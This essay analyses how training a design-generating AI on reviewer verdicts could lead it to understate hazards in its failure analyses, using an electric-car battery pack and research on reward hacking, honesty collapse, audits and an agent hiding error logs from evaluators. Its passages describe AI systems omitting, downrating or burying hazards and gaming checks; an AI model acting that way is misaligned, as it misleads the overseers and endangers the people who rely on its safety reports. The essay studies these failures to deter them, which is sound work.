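# Incentives for a design-generating AI to understate hazards in its own failure analyses

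## How a design system comes to judge its own designs

A design system is an AI system that generates engineering designs and writes a failure analysis of each one, which is a structured list of the ways the design can fail, with causes, effects and ratings of severity and likelihood. This is convenient because the system already has the design's details. A reviewer, either a person or a program, reads the design and the analysis together and accepts the design, rejects it or scores it. A frank list of hazards, meaning conditions of the design that can lead to harm, may make a good verdict less likely. If so, developers who train the system on the reviewer's verdicts push it to understate hazards by leaving them out, rating them too low, or wording them so that the reviewer gives them too little weight.

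The example throughout is a battery pack for an electric car. The brief requires cells that stay cool and at an even temperature, a pump that does not work too hard, and a pack that fits under the floor. The design system returns a drawing and a failure analysis. In the drawing, the cells sit on a metal plate, a pump pushes coolant through a channel in the plate, fittings join the hoses, and a controller called the battery management system (BMS) monitors charge and temperature.

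The drawing half of this example already exists. *Risk-Aware Generative Inpainting for Optimized Design Editing of EV Battery Cooling Channels* (Jeong, Lee and Kang, 2026) describes a system that improves the channel layout of a 480 by 350 mm cooling plate. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, erases a patch of the channel and redraws it. The score adds up average temperature, unevenness of temperature, pressure drop and a small penalty for corners, and the program accepts an edit only if the channel is still one continuous path that connects to its inlet and outlet. The score has no term for leaks. The system doesn't write a failure analysis either, so that half of the example is hypothetical, though an ordinary language model could write one.

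### What a failure analysis contains

The most familiar format is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a version of which appears in US military procedures from 1949. *Safety Management of Automotive Rechargeable Energy Storage Systems* (Brewer, Nasser and colleagues, 2018), a study of generic car batteries for the US road safety agency, lists its steps. The analyst writes down each function of the item, the ways it could fail, the effects of each failure with a severity rating, and the causes. The analyst then estimates how likely each cause is, lists the controls that would prevent or detect it, and estimates how likely those controls are to catch it. The study covered only the steps up to the causes, because the rest need data from a specific design, which a generic battery doesn't have. A reviewer also depends most on whoever made the design for those later steps.

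Two rows for the battery pack might look like this. The ratings are invented and use the ten-point scales common in the car industry, where 10 is worst. A detection rating of 10 means nothing would reveal the fault in time.

| Item and function | Failure | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hose fitting: keep coolant in the loop | Coolant leaks inside the pack | Seal hardens with age, or a worker under-tightens it | Short circuit, fire, thermal runaway (heating that feeds itself) | 10 | 3 | 7 | 210 |
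| Pump: circulate coolant | Flow drops | Bearing wear | Cells run warm and the BMS cuts power | 6 | 4 | 2 | 48 |

Engineers call the product the risk priority number and work on the largest first. The measure is crude because the ratings only put things in order (an 8 is not twice as bad as a 4), yet multiplication treats them as quantities. A deadly fault that is rare and easy to spot can score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 and rank below the worn pump. In 2019, a joint American and German industry handbook for car makers replaced the product with a set of action priorities. The product still makes it easy to see how far changing one rating can move a row in the ranking.

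The leak row has a real counterpart, in a stationary battery rather than a car. In July 2021, two container-sized Tesla units burned out at the Victorian Big Battery in Australia while contractors were bringing the site into service. Energy Safe Victoria's *Statement of Technical Findings* (2021) gives a leak in the cooling system as the most likely cause. The leak short-circuited an electronic component, and the resulting fire set off thermal runaway in the neighboring battery compartment and then spread to the second unit. Someone had correctly used a key lock to take the first unit off line, but the lock also shut down its telemetry, its cooling and the protection system that could have disconnected the faulty battery. The site's control system needed 24 hours to connect fully to a new unit, and this one had been running for 13. A detection rating of 2, based on the unit's alarms, would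 have been fair in normal operation but badly wrong for the unit where the fire started.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from a function and applies a fixed set of guidewords to it, such as "loss of function", "less than intended" or "incorrect direction". Applied to "circulate coolant", "less than intended" leads to the worn pump, and "loss of function" leads to an empty loop and so to the leak. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from commands. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sets out STPA's four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control loops, find the commands that could be unsafe, and work out how each could come about. A command can be unsafe because the controller fails to give it, gives it when it would cause harm, gives it too early, too late or out of order,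 or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

STPA can find accidents in which no part has failed. Suppose the BMS stops sending its "request cooling" command whenever the driver parks. Above a certain temperature, lithium-ion cells can go on heating themselves with no electrical load, so a fire could follow although every component works to specification. An FMEA, which asks how each part might fail, can easily miss that case. The choice of method matters less for identifying the top-level dangers. Brewer and colleagues had separate teams run HAZOP twice and STPA once, and all three analyses found substantially the same four dangers to the vehicle: overheating and fire, release of chemicals, electric shock, and sudden loss of drive power.

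### How training changes what the system writes

Reinforcement learning changes a model by scoring what it produces. For the battery pack it would go as follows. Developers give the system a brief, and the system produces several replies, each a drawing with its failure analysis. The replies differ because the model picks its output partly at random. A program or a person assigns each reply a number, the reward. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more probable and replies like the low-scoring ones less so. The cycle then repeats, often many thousands of times. In the simplest version the adjustment is

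$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the brief, y is the whole reply, and π is the probability that a model with parameters θ writes that reply. R is the reward, and b is a baseline, often the average reward of other attempts. If a reply scores above the baseline, training makes every part of it more likely, including the wording of the failure analysis.

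What this does to the analysis depends on where the reward comes from.

- **A simulator** calculates how the design performs. Jeong and colleagues describe an earlier cooling-channel system by Kim and Han that learned in this way, with a fluid-flow simulator inside the training loop. (Their own final method does not use reinforcement learning, which had made its predictions worse.) A simulator never reads the failure analysis. If the system writes the analysis after the drawing, the credit and blame that fall on its wording are accidental and tend to cancel out.
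- **An acceptance decision** gives, say, 1 for a design that passes review and 0 for one that does not.
- **A human rating** gives a grade, or a preference between two replies. Developers often train a second model to predict such ratings and use its predictions as the reward.
- **An automated reviewer** is a model or program that reads the reply and scores it, usually against written criteria.

People and programs in the last three roles can read the failure analysis, so its wording can affect the score systematically.

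Reward hacking is earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Examples would be a layout that exploits an error in the simulator, or a failure analysis full of stock phrases that a hurried reviewer takes for thoroughness. The cooling-plate work shows how easily a score can stop measuring what it was meant to measure. Full simulation takes about ten minutes per layout on 64 processor cores, so Jeong and colleagues trained a fast evaluator to imitate it. At one stage their program fed that evaluator drawings without the inlet and outlet. The program reported no error and the scores looked plausible, but they had almost no correlation with the physics (about 0.04) and reversed the apparent ranking of the methods.

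With that mistake fixed, a search over 200 rounds cut the evaluator's score from 1.417 to 0.131 in one setting, where lower is better. Full simulation of 30 designs per setting confirmed an improvement when the edits covered larger patches, but not when they covered the smallest. Jeong and colleagues warn that late rounds push designs towards the edge of the evaluator's training data, where its errors grow, which is the usual route into reward hacking. They checked their final method for reward hacking and found no link between its advantage and the evaluator's errors, so the study illustrates the risk but is not an example of reward hacking.

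### Five ways to understate one row

Understatement can take several forms, and the leak row can go through all of them.

| Form | What happens to the coolant-leak row |
|---|---|
| Omission | The row is absent. The pump row is still there. |
| Lowered rating | Severity drops from 10 to 6 ("damage to electronics") and occurrence from 3 to 1. The product is 42, below the worn pump. |
| Narrowed scope | A note limits the analysis to normal driving with all monitoring active. Detection drops from 7 to 2 and the product from 210 to 60. |
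| Vague wording | "Sealing performance may vary over service life; monitor as appropriate." |
| Burial | The row is complete and correct, at number 143 of 180, between a faded label and a scratched cover. |

Only the omission and perhaps the vague wording would look like faults to someone reading the analysis. Lowered ratings are hard to challenge because honest ratings also depend heavily on judgement. Brewer and colleagues also rated their hazards under ISO 26262, a car safety standard that combines severity, exposure (how much of the time the dangerous situation exists) and controllability (whether people can still avoid the harm). The ratings run from "QM", where ordinary quality management is enough, through A, B and C to D, the strictest. Thermal events received ratings ranging from QM to D, depending on the scenario. In one worked example, a battery overcharges in a home garage, at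 night or otherwise unattended, while people are in the house, and the scenario is rated C. Lowering its exposure by two steps would make it an A. A severity of zero removes a scenario from the classification. The analysts gave that score to the release of gas from cells in the same garage because they judged that nobody was at risk.

Siddique (2026) goes further in *The Competence Shadow*, arguing that the severity of a failure can't be judged without its context. An unexpected arm movement by a robot may be minor in a supervised factory cell and critical in the home of someone with dementia. He adds that experienced engineers will build different analyses of the same system for good reasons, and that nobody can verify before deployment that a list of failures is complete. These are arguments rather than measurements, but they seem right about the list as a whole. They apply much less to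 a single entry, because once someone has written down that a fitting may leak, an engineer can pressurize the loop and check whether it does.

Scope raises a different difficulty, since every analysis has to leave something out. Brewer and colleagues reasonably left out unintended acceleration because it would need a fault outside the battery. Leaving out servicing, during which the Australian unit burned, can look just as reasonable to someone who doesn't know the history. Long lists are normal too. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 5 components and 20 commands can generate 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios. A reviewer who finds the leak at number 143 has no reason, from the list's length alone, to think it was put there to hide it.

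### Why a hazard goes missing

If the analysis omits the leak row, the system may not have known about the hazard. Here, a system "knows" a hazard if it gives the right answer when someone asks about it directly. If an engineer asks what would happen if this fitting leaked, and the answer misses the electronics underneath, the omission reflects a gap in competence. Such gaps are common enough. In one evaluation that Siddique cites, about half of the unsafe commands GPT-4 listed needed expert correction. Better models or fuller drawings would help.

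Alternatively, the system may answer correctly when asked about a hazard but have had no reason to mention it unprompted. The template may have had space for only ten rows, or the example analyses in its training data may have ignored assembly errors. A better request, such as "list every fitting and say what happens if it leaks", will probably restore the missing row.

The remaining possibility is that training removed the leak from the analysis. An engineer could check by giving the same brief to two versions of the system, one from before it trained on reviewers' verdicts and one from after. If only the earlier version lists the leak, but both still answer the direct question, then the system has stopped reporting a hazard it can still identify. A better request might restore the row here too, but more training on the same verdicts would tend to remove it again. The test can miss cases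 where training also damages the answer to the direct question. Questioning only the final version would then suggest that the system lacks the knowledge, so comparing versions is more informative. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison for a design generator trained on acceptance.

The system can come to omit the leak row without planning to deceive anyone, or even having any representation of the reviewer. Some of its replies will lack the row by chance. If reviewers accept those replies more often, the adjustment makes them more probable, and after enough rounds the row is rare. Selection had a similar effect in the cooling plate work, where nobody would suspect a motive. When Jeong and colleagues raised the penalty for corners, the staircase shapes in their channels became scarcer because the search kept layouts that scored better. Their search selects among drawings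 without retraining the model that makes them, whereas reinforcement learning would store the preference in the model itself.

A system could also understate hazards because it acts on a belief about what the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. Its analysis might be identical to one written by a system with a trained habit of leaving out leaks, but the two systems should behave differently under a new reviewer who rewards the reporting of every real hazard. The trained habit would tend to persist, at least until further training removed it, while a reward-seeking system that recognised the new terms would start listing leaks immediately.

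## When a candid report costs reward

Suppose the design system has drawn a pack with a hose fitting directly above the electronics, so a leak there would cause a short circuit. Some of the system's replies list the leak in the failure analysis and some leave it out. Whether training favors either version depends on what the reward counts.

### Three rewards for the same pack

If the reward is simulated performance, the two versions score the same, and only side effects can change the leak row. A length limit could cause such an effect. If replies over the limit score zero, replies with shorter analyses do better, and rows about serious hazards such as fires disappear along with rows about minor ones such as faded labels.

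Shared weights are another source, because the same parameters produce the drawing and the analysis, and a habit from one task can turn up in the other. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, found a case of this in software. They trained models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to repair faulty programs, rewarding them only for passing unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's output. Training never included a correct program. Before and after training, the team asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct. The share of these programs they left alone fell from 30.6% to 19.3% in the smallest model, from 36.6% to 30.7% in the middle one and from 31.1% to 26.9% in the largest.

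A request to fix something suggests that it is broken, so these levels are weak evidence of how models would respond to a neutral question. But the request was the same before and after training, so the drop is real. In this case, a performance-only reward led models to find more faults that did not exist, which is the opposite of understatement. Training on battery packs might not have a side effect in the same direction.

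When reward depends only on whether the reviewer accepts the design, the leak row affects reward only if it changes the verdict. A pack that would pass even with the row, or fail even without it, earns the same reward either way. The incentive to omit the row is therefore confined to borderline designs, where the reviewer most needs the information.

When a reviewer gives a grade instead of a pass or fail, the AI has an incentive to understate hazards even if the pack is certain to pass. The pack may get 7 out of 10 with the leak row and 8 without it, and any other row that worries the reviewer can also lower the grade. Wording matters more too, since "monitor as appropriate" may lower the grade less than "fire". But some reviewers may take a frank list as a sign of good engineering and raise the grade.

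### What hiding the leak is worth

In an example with invented figures, an accepted design earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. The reviewer accepts the pack with probability 0.80 if the analysis hides the leak and 0.65 if it discloses it. If half of the system's replies disclose the leak, the average reward is 0.725. Replies that hide it average 0.075 above that, and replies that disclose it average 0.075 below. Most candid replies still pass, so single verdicts are noisy, but over thousands of rounds the difference makes the row disclosing the leak rarer.

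If the reviewer discovers a hidden leak with probability d and then always rejects the design, hiding the leak earns 0.80(1 − d) on average. This is more than the 0.65 for reporting it as long as d is below 18.75%. If discovery also subtracts 1 from the system's reward, hiding earns 0.80(1 − d) − d, and the break-even probability falls to about 8.3%. A penalty of 4 would lower it to 3.1%.

Accepting candid reports more often can deter hiding as much as a penalty can. If the reviewer accepted them with probability 0.75, hiding a hazard would stop earning more reward than reporting it once the detection probability d reached 6.25%, even with no penalty. For a hazard that no reviewer can detect, d is zero and the size of the penalty makes no difference.

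The system could also move the fitting to remove the flaw. If the new layout performs as well, the pack earns 0.80 with an honest clean report and no risk of discovery, so training should favor this reply over the other two. But training can only reinforce replies the system produces, and leaving out a row is much easier than finding a better layout.

### The general audit condition

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, put the trade-off in general terms. In their model one agent proposes an action and gives reasons, and a second agent audits some proposals before deciding. Misreporting stops paying when

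$$p_{\text{detect}}(q)\,(V+L) \;\ge\; V + C(\text{honest}) - C(\text{misleading})$$

V is what the proposer gains when a bad proposal gets through, and L is what it loses when an audit exposes the misreport. The audit intensity q is the chance that an audit takes place, and p_detect(q) is the overall chance of exposure, meaning that an audit takes place and finds the problem. The two C terms measure the burden of writing each report, in words, delay and forgone work. An honest failure analysis is a little longer, so its C is slightly higher, and a length penalty in the reward would widen the gap.

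The paper prints the version above with C(misleading) and C(honest), the effort of writing each report, swapped, apparently by mistake. In its setup, the expected payoff is (1 − p_detect)V − p_detect·L − C(misleading) for misreporting and −C(honest) for honesty, which gives the version above. Under the printed version, a lie that took more work to write would be harder to deter.

With equal writing costs, and V and L both set to 1, the condition asks for a 50% chance of exposure. The battery example needed only 8.3% because its honest option is better. Bańka and Chudziak's honest proposer earns nothing, whereas a candid analysis of the pack still passes 65% of the time. Let a_h be the chance of acceptance for a report that hides the hazard and a_c the chance for a candid one. The condition then becomes

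$$d \;\ge\; \frac{(a_h-a_c)\,V + C(\text{candid}) - C(\text{hiding})}{a_h V + L}$$

When both kinds of report take equal effort to write, this gives both of the earlier figures. The required audit rate rises as reviewers become harsher on candor, and would go from 8.3% to 44% if they rejected every candid report.

Bańka and Chudziak tested their protocol on two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader and a risk manager, with audits of 30% of proposals. Under each of three payoff settings, fewer than 1% of approved proposals broke the rules. In one setting, with V = 2 and L = 1, the condition requires a 67% chance of exposure if writing costs are ignored. Auditing 30% of proposals can't provide that, so the threat of audits does not explain the low rate of violations. The agents were following prompts and had not been trained on these payoffs, so the experiment is weak evidence of what training would do.

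In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles and a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems, both under audits. A simple check set the reward, and the models were already cheating it in about a quarter of their answers, for example by supplying their own test. A stricter check could expose the cheating. The team compared giving a caught cheat the same reward as an ordinary failure with penalizing it so that its reward was as far below a failure's as a success's is above it.

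Even with the strict check on every passing programming answer, the milder treatment left cheating at 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% of answers near the end of three runs, while the penalty removed it. This is because the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If a group holds only honest failures and caught cheats, and both receive the same reward, no answer is above or below average and the model learns nothing from that group. The same would happen with the battery pack if a reviewer rejected every candid report and every report caught hiding something.

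The amount of auditing also mattered. If the penalty equals the gain (V = L), the simple condition requires a 50% chance of exposure. Consistent with this, when Li and colleagues audited a random third of the passing programming answers, cheating persisted in 36% to 56% of answers, compared with 53% with no audits.

Targeting audits at the groups with the fewest passing answers required much less auditing. Checking 20% of passing answers was enough in two runs, while 10% was too little in two others. When most of a group fails, a cheat that passes scores far above the group's average, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. In a group of 16, the boost to a cheat is about seven times as large when 2 answers pass as when 14 do. The placement of audits can therefore matter as much as their number, but the simple condition doesn't account for placement. The runs lasted only 40 steps, and the strict check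 was assumed to be reliable.

### A threshold for honest verdicts

A penalty punishes hiding. A reward can also pay for candor directly, and Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out how much it has to pay. Their clearest example is a model that judges whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm that by running it. It can also answer "correct", which no set of tests can fully confirm. The reward pays b for "correct" without checking it, r for a counterexample that the checker accepts, and nothing for one that it rejects. (This b is a payment, unlike the baseline b in the formula for reinforcement learning given earlier.)

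On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays b. A counterexample pays r with probability p, the rate at which the checker accepts the model's attempts. Suppose GRPO samples n answers, of which k are bluffs and the rest are attempts. The group's average reward is then expected to be

$$\frac{k\,b + (n-k)\,p\,r}{n}$$

Subtracting this from what each kind of answer earns gives its advantage, the amount by which it beats the average:

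$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b)$$

The fractions are positive in any group that contains both kinds of answer, so only the sign of pr − b matters. The baseline prediction is therefore that honesty survives if pr/b is above 1 and collapses if it is below 1.

A model can learn to stop reporting bugs even when an attempt earns only slightly less than a bluff. One of the code models had p = 0.735, and in one run b was 0.30 and r was 0.388, so an attempt earned 0.285 on average, 0.015 less than a bluff. The share of buggy programs this model flagged as buggy fell from 66% before training to zero by step 20.

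Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction in seven conditions. Four use a logic task in which the model receives facts and if-then rules and decides whether a given statement follows from them. The answer "it follows" is rewarded without a check, while the honest alternative comes with a full list of everything that does follow. The proofs are two or three levels deep. In two of these conditions, the model first had extra training that rewarded only valid certificates, which raised p. Two other conditions use code. The last uses school arithmetic, where "I don't know" earns the guaranteed reward, so a collapse means that the model stops answering.

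A run survives if, at the end, the model gives the honest verdict on at least 60% of the relevant test items, and collapses if it does so on 20% or less. Among the values of pr/b at which every run collapsed, one ratio column gives the value closest to the threshold. The other does the same for the values at which every run survived.

| Condition | Model size | p | All runs collapse | All runs survive | Seeds at each end |
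|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two levels | 3B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2 and 4 |
| Logic, two levels, extra training | 3B | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1 and 1 |
| Logic, three levels | 3B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1 and 2 |
| Logic, three levels, extra training | 3B | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 | 3 at the upper end |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1 and 1 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1 and 1 |
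| Arithmetic | 1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 2 and 1 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, and Bottman and Oblomkov fitted no constants to get that result. This is good evidence that keeping the ratio above 1 prevents collapse, but weaker evidence that the change between honest and dishonest reporting happens at exactly 1. Many ends of the brackets around the threshold rest on a single run, and the brackets for code are wide. Three code runs at ratios of 1.25 and 1.6 finished with 39%, 49% and 58% of the buggy programs called buggy. Those rates were still rising, but they were below the 60% that counts as survival.

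The threshold also depends on how training normalizes rewards. These runs subtracted the group's average reward but, unlike standard GRPO, did not divide by the spread of rewards within the group. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing would lower the threshold for the first logic model from 1 to about 0.77, but they did not train a model that way.

### Why honesty can fall before it rises

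The baseline considers only the programs on which "correct" is a bluff. On sound programs it is the right answer, and training rightly makes it more common there. The model uses the same weights for both kinds of program, so this push carries over to the buggy ones. With that effect included, a training step makes the model more honest on buggy programs when

$$\frac{\tilde p\, r}{b} - 1 \;>\; \kappa, \qquad \text{where} \quad \kappa = \frac{c}{b} \times s \times \frac{W_o}{W_t}$$

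The correction κ (kappa) is the strength of the pull from the sound programs. W_o and W_t measure how undecided the model still is on the sound and the buggy programs, respectively. A program adds 1/4 if the model is split evenly between the two verdicts, and nothing if the model always gives the same verdict. On sound programs, c is the difference in reward between the right verdict and the wrong one, and on code it equals b. The coupling s measures how far an update on sound programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, compared with an update on buggy programs themselves. It is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if the model treats every program alike. The rate p̃ is the acceptance rate p with more weight on the programs where the model is still undecided.

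On the 3B code model, s was 0.89 and W_o/W_t was 1.04, so κ started at about 0.92. Allowing for the difference between p̃ and p, honesty needed a ratio of roughly 2.1 to rise from the first step. The model soon becomes nearly unanimous on the sound programs, so W_o shrinks, κ falls, and the required ratio drops back towards 1. In a run with a ratio between 1 and 2.1, honesty should therefore fall at first and then rise.

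In the run at a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the model called buggy fell from 66% to 26% in ten steps, stayed at 0% or 1% from step 20 to step 60, and then climbed to 39% by step 100. A developer who stopped at step 60 would have had a model that called nearly every program correct, although the ratio was above 1. The drop was much smaller in the first logic condition, where honesty at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%.

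To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the same code model at 1.25 on buggy programs only, which sets κ to zero. The dip disappeared, and the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy at step 10 and all of them at step 20. By step 30 it was also calling every sound program buggy. This was only one run, but it suggests that sound examples both cause the dip and limit false alarms.

### A checker against a lottery

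In some runs, bluffs did not replace attempts even though the ratio started slightly below 1. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to practice. Because a checker rewards only valid attempts, the model gets better at making them. This raises p, and the ratio can pass 1 before bluffs replace the attempts. The "race" in the paper's title is between this improvement and the spread of bluffs.

They tested the idea with a lottery that gives an honest verdict a reward of r with a fixed probability, equal to the model's starting p. The lottery and the checker give the same average reward at first, but the lottery gives the model no reason to improve. In the first logic condition at a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker fell to between 6% and 48% honest and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The acceptance rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio to about 1.06. All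 four runs with the lottery ended at 1% honest or less.

Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five runs with the checker survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. All nine lottery runs collapsed. The rise in p was mostly real improvement. Avoiding items the model found hard accounted for about 1 of the 12 points gained at 0.95.

The race helps only in a narrow range. At 0.93 one of two runs with the checker survived, and at 0.80 none did. In the harder logic condition, none of the three runs at 0.92 survived. Bottman and Oblomkov had recorded in advance a prediction that each of these three had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving. Their proposal to give a large reward at first and reduce it once p has risen relies on the same mechanism.

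If a reviewer gave a design system credit for the hazards listed in its failure analysis without testing any of them, a plausible invented hazard would earn as much reward as a real one. The system would then have no incentive to get better at finding real hazards.

### Paying too much for hazards

Raising r can hurt as well as help, contrary to what the baseline suggests. The coupling works in both directions, so a strong push towards "buggy" on buggy programs can carry over to sound ones. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from measurements made before training that this carried-over push would outweigh the pull of the sound programs above a ratio of about 2.2. The table gives the percentage of each kind of program that the two code models judged correctly, with one run per row for each model. All the runs lasted 100 steps except Phi's at 1.25, which lasted 200.

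| Ratio pr/b | Coder: buggy called buggy | Coder: sound called correct | Phi: buggy called buggy | Phi: sound called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66 | 80 | 65 | 74 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 39 | 97 | 49 | 94 |
| 2.00 | 74 | 79 | 66 | 78 |
| 3.00 | 93 | 45 | 87 | 52 |

At a ratio of 3, the models missed fewer bugs but raised many more false alarms, calling only 45% and 52% of sound programs correct. Because half of the test programs were sound, the coder's overall accuracy fell to about 69%, below the 76% it reached at a ratio of 2 and the 73% it had before training. Phi's accuracy was about 70%, the same as before training.

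The models raised these false alarms because the rewards on buggy programs had changed how they judged sound programs too. They were not fooling the checker, since no counterexample to a sound program can be valid. A false alarm therefore received no reward, while "correct" received b. A developer who responded only by making the checker stricter would miss the cause.

The safe range for the ratio was also narrow. On code, honesty rose from the start only when the ratio was above about 2.1, and false alarms began to increase at about 2.2. A ratio between 1 and 2.1 avoided the increase in false alarms, but honesty dipped early on.

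The logic task showed almost none of this over-reporting, even at a ratio of 3, because the correct verdict on the other items earned more reward than b, which kept those verdicts from changing. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a similar effect in work by Cheng, Dai and Sun, where a model trained not to agree with false claims called 51.5% of true statements false, up from 38.5% before the training.

### What the collapsed models still represent

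When a model stops reporting bugs, it may have lost the ability to recognize them. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on the two-level logic task with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They trained the probe before reinforcement learning to detect whether a statement follows from the rules, then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models, which answered "it follows" nearly every time. Given one statement that follows and one that does not, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

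That supports the word "bluffing", since the distinction had survived inside the model. But the scores for the statements that do not follow had moved towards the other group, in the same direction as the model's answers, so with its original cutoff the probe misclassified between 55% and 98% of them. The probe was also linear and read only one position in the text.

The result suggests that asking a design system directly about a hazard its analysis omits may not be a reliable test, since the collapsed logic models answered a direct question incorrectly. Where training has damaged direct answers in this way, a probe fitted on the earlier version of the model may reveal knowledge of the hazard that questioning cannot.

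### From programs to battery packs

A clearance, the claim that no further hazard exists, resembles the verdict "correct", because a test can refute it but not fully confirm it. A confirmed hazard, one that a test or an expert has shown to be real, resembles a bug with a valid counterexample. On this reading, b is the reward for a clean report, r is the reward for a confirmed hazard, and p is the share of reported hazards that turn out to be real. This mapping is an inference, because Bottman and Oblomkov tested logic, code and arithmetic with models of at most 3.8 billion parameters, none of which had designed what it was judging.

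In the worked example, a clean report on the flawed pack earns 0.80 on average. If tests confirm 60% of the hazards that the system reports, a confirmed hazard must earn more than 0.80/0.60, or about 1.33, for a candid report to earn more than a clean one. Plain acceptance falls well short of that, giving the candid report 0.65, or 0.81 times the clean report's reward. At a ratio of 0.80, every logic run without the extra training collapsed, even with a checker.

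The mix of designs in training would also matter. Half of the programs in the code experiments were sound. If nine in ten packs were sound and the code model's other measurements carried over, κ would start above 8 instead of near 1, and the early pull towards clean reports would be far stronger. The ratio at which false alarms dominate would also rise, because the larger share of sound packs would discourage them more.

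A failure analysis is also a list, whereas the code models gave a single verdict, so the system can report ten real hazards and still call the one that matters safe. If every confirmed hazard earns the same reward, the system gains most by listing the hazards that are easiest to confirm. An inspector can verify a faded label in seconds, while a seal that hardens over eight years may need a long aging test, so p is close to 1 for the label and much lower for the seal. A flat reward per hazard would then fill the analysis with faded labels and scratched covers, and could still leave out the leak.

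## What follows when the reviewer cannot see the hazard

Most reviewers will never run a long aging test on a seal. They judge the pack from a drawing, some simulation results and whatever the design system has written. If no check available to them can confirm a hazard, p is zero in the ratio pr/b, and a reward for confirmed hazards, however large, gives the design system no incentive to report it.

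### Training on how good a design looks

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes reinforcement learning from human feedback when people see only part of each result. In this method, people compare pairs of results, and training rewards whatever they tend to prefer. In the paper's model, a person forms a belief about the unseen part of each result and usually picks the result with the higher expected value under that belief. The training algorithm treats the choice as a judgment of the whole result. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns how good each result looks to a person, and it favors the policy (the rule for choosing what to do) whose results look best.

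Let G be the true value of a result, and G_obs the value that the reviewer expects after seeing the visible part. The overestimation and underestimation errors are

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

For a policy π, J(π) and J_obs(π) are the averages of G and G_obs over the results it produces, and a bar over an error marks its average. A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if reviewers overestimate it more and it also looks better to them:

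$$\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

It shows overjustification if reviewers underestimate it less but it is worth less:

$$\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second definition needs an example because a smaller underestimate sounds like progress. Lang and colleagues describe a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work in detail. The adviser is better informed, but the meeting leaves no time to plan the next steps.

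Their theorem concerns a policy that has the best possible J_obs but not the best J. Compared with a truly optimal policy that does not also have the best J_obs, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any result, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, and averaging gives

$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The policy that training favors looks better than the truly optimal policy but is worth less, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. That gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the favored policy must lead to more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Deceptive inflation does not require intent, despite its name.

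In their main example, an agent installs graphics software and can add a command that hides error messages. A failed installation costs 5 points, and hiding the failure costs a further r. An evaluator who finds no message in the log suspects, with probability p_H, that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise assumes that it never tried. A hidden failure then looks like a loss of p_H(5 + r) on average, while a visible one looks like a loss of 5. Training favors hiding whenever

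$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

If r is 5, open logging is the better strategy only when the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is more likely than not, and if r is zero, even strong suspicion is not enough. When Lang and colleagues ran the training with a simulated evaluator, the switch from hiding to open logging happened exactly where the formula predicts.

Suspicion can also do damage by causing overjustification. In a version of the example where the installation fails too often to be worth trying, an evaluator whose suspicion is above the threshold pushes the agent to try it anyway, with logging on, because stopping would look like a hidden failure.

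No people took part in these tests, though Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which trained models misled human evaluators. They concede that real people don't calculate expected values this way, but they regard the assumption as optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

### Two seals that look the same

The battery pack can illustrate both effects, using invented figures. Suppose the design system can choose between two seals for the fitting above the electronics. The durable seal is bulky and narrows the coolant channel, and a pack with it is worth 8. The slim seal allows better cooling, which would make the pack worth 9, but it hardens with age, and the expected harm from leaks reduces that value by 5, to 4.

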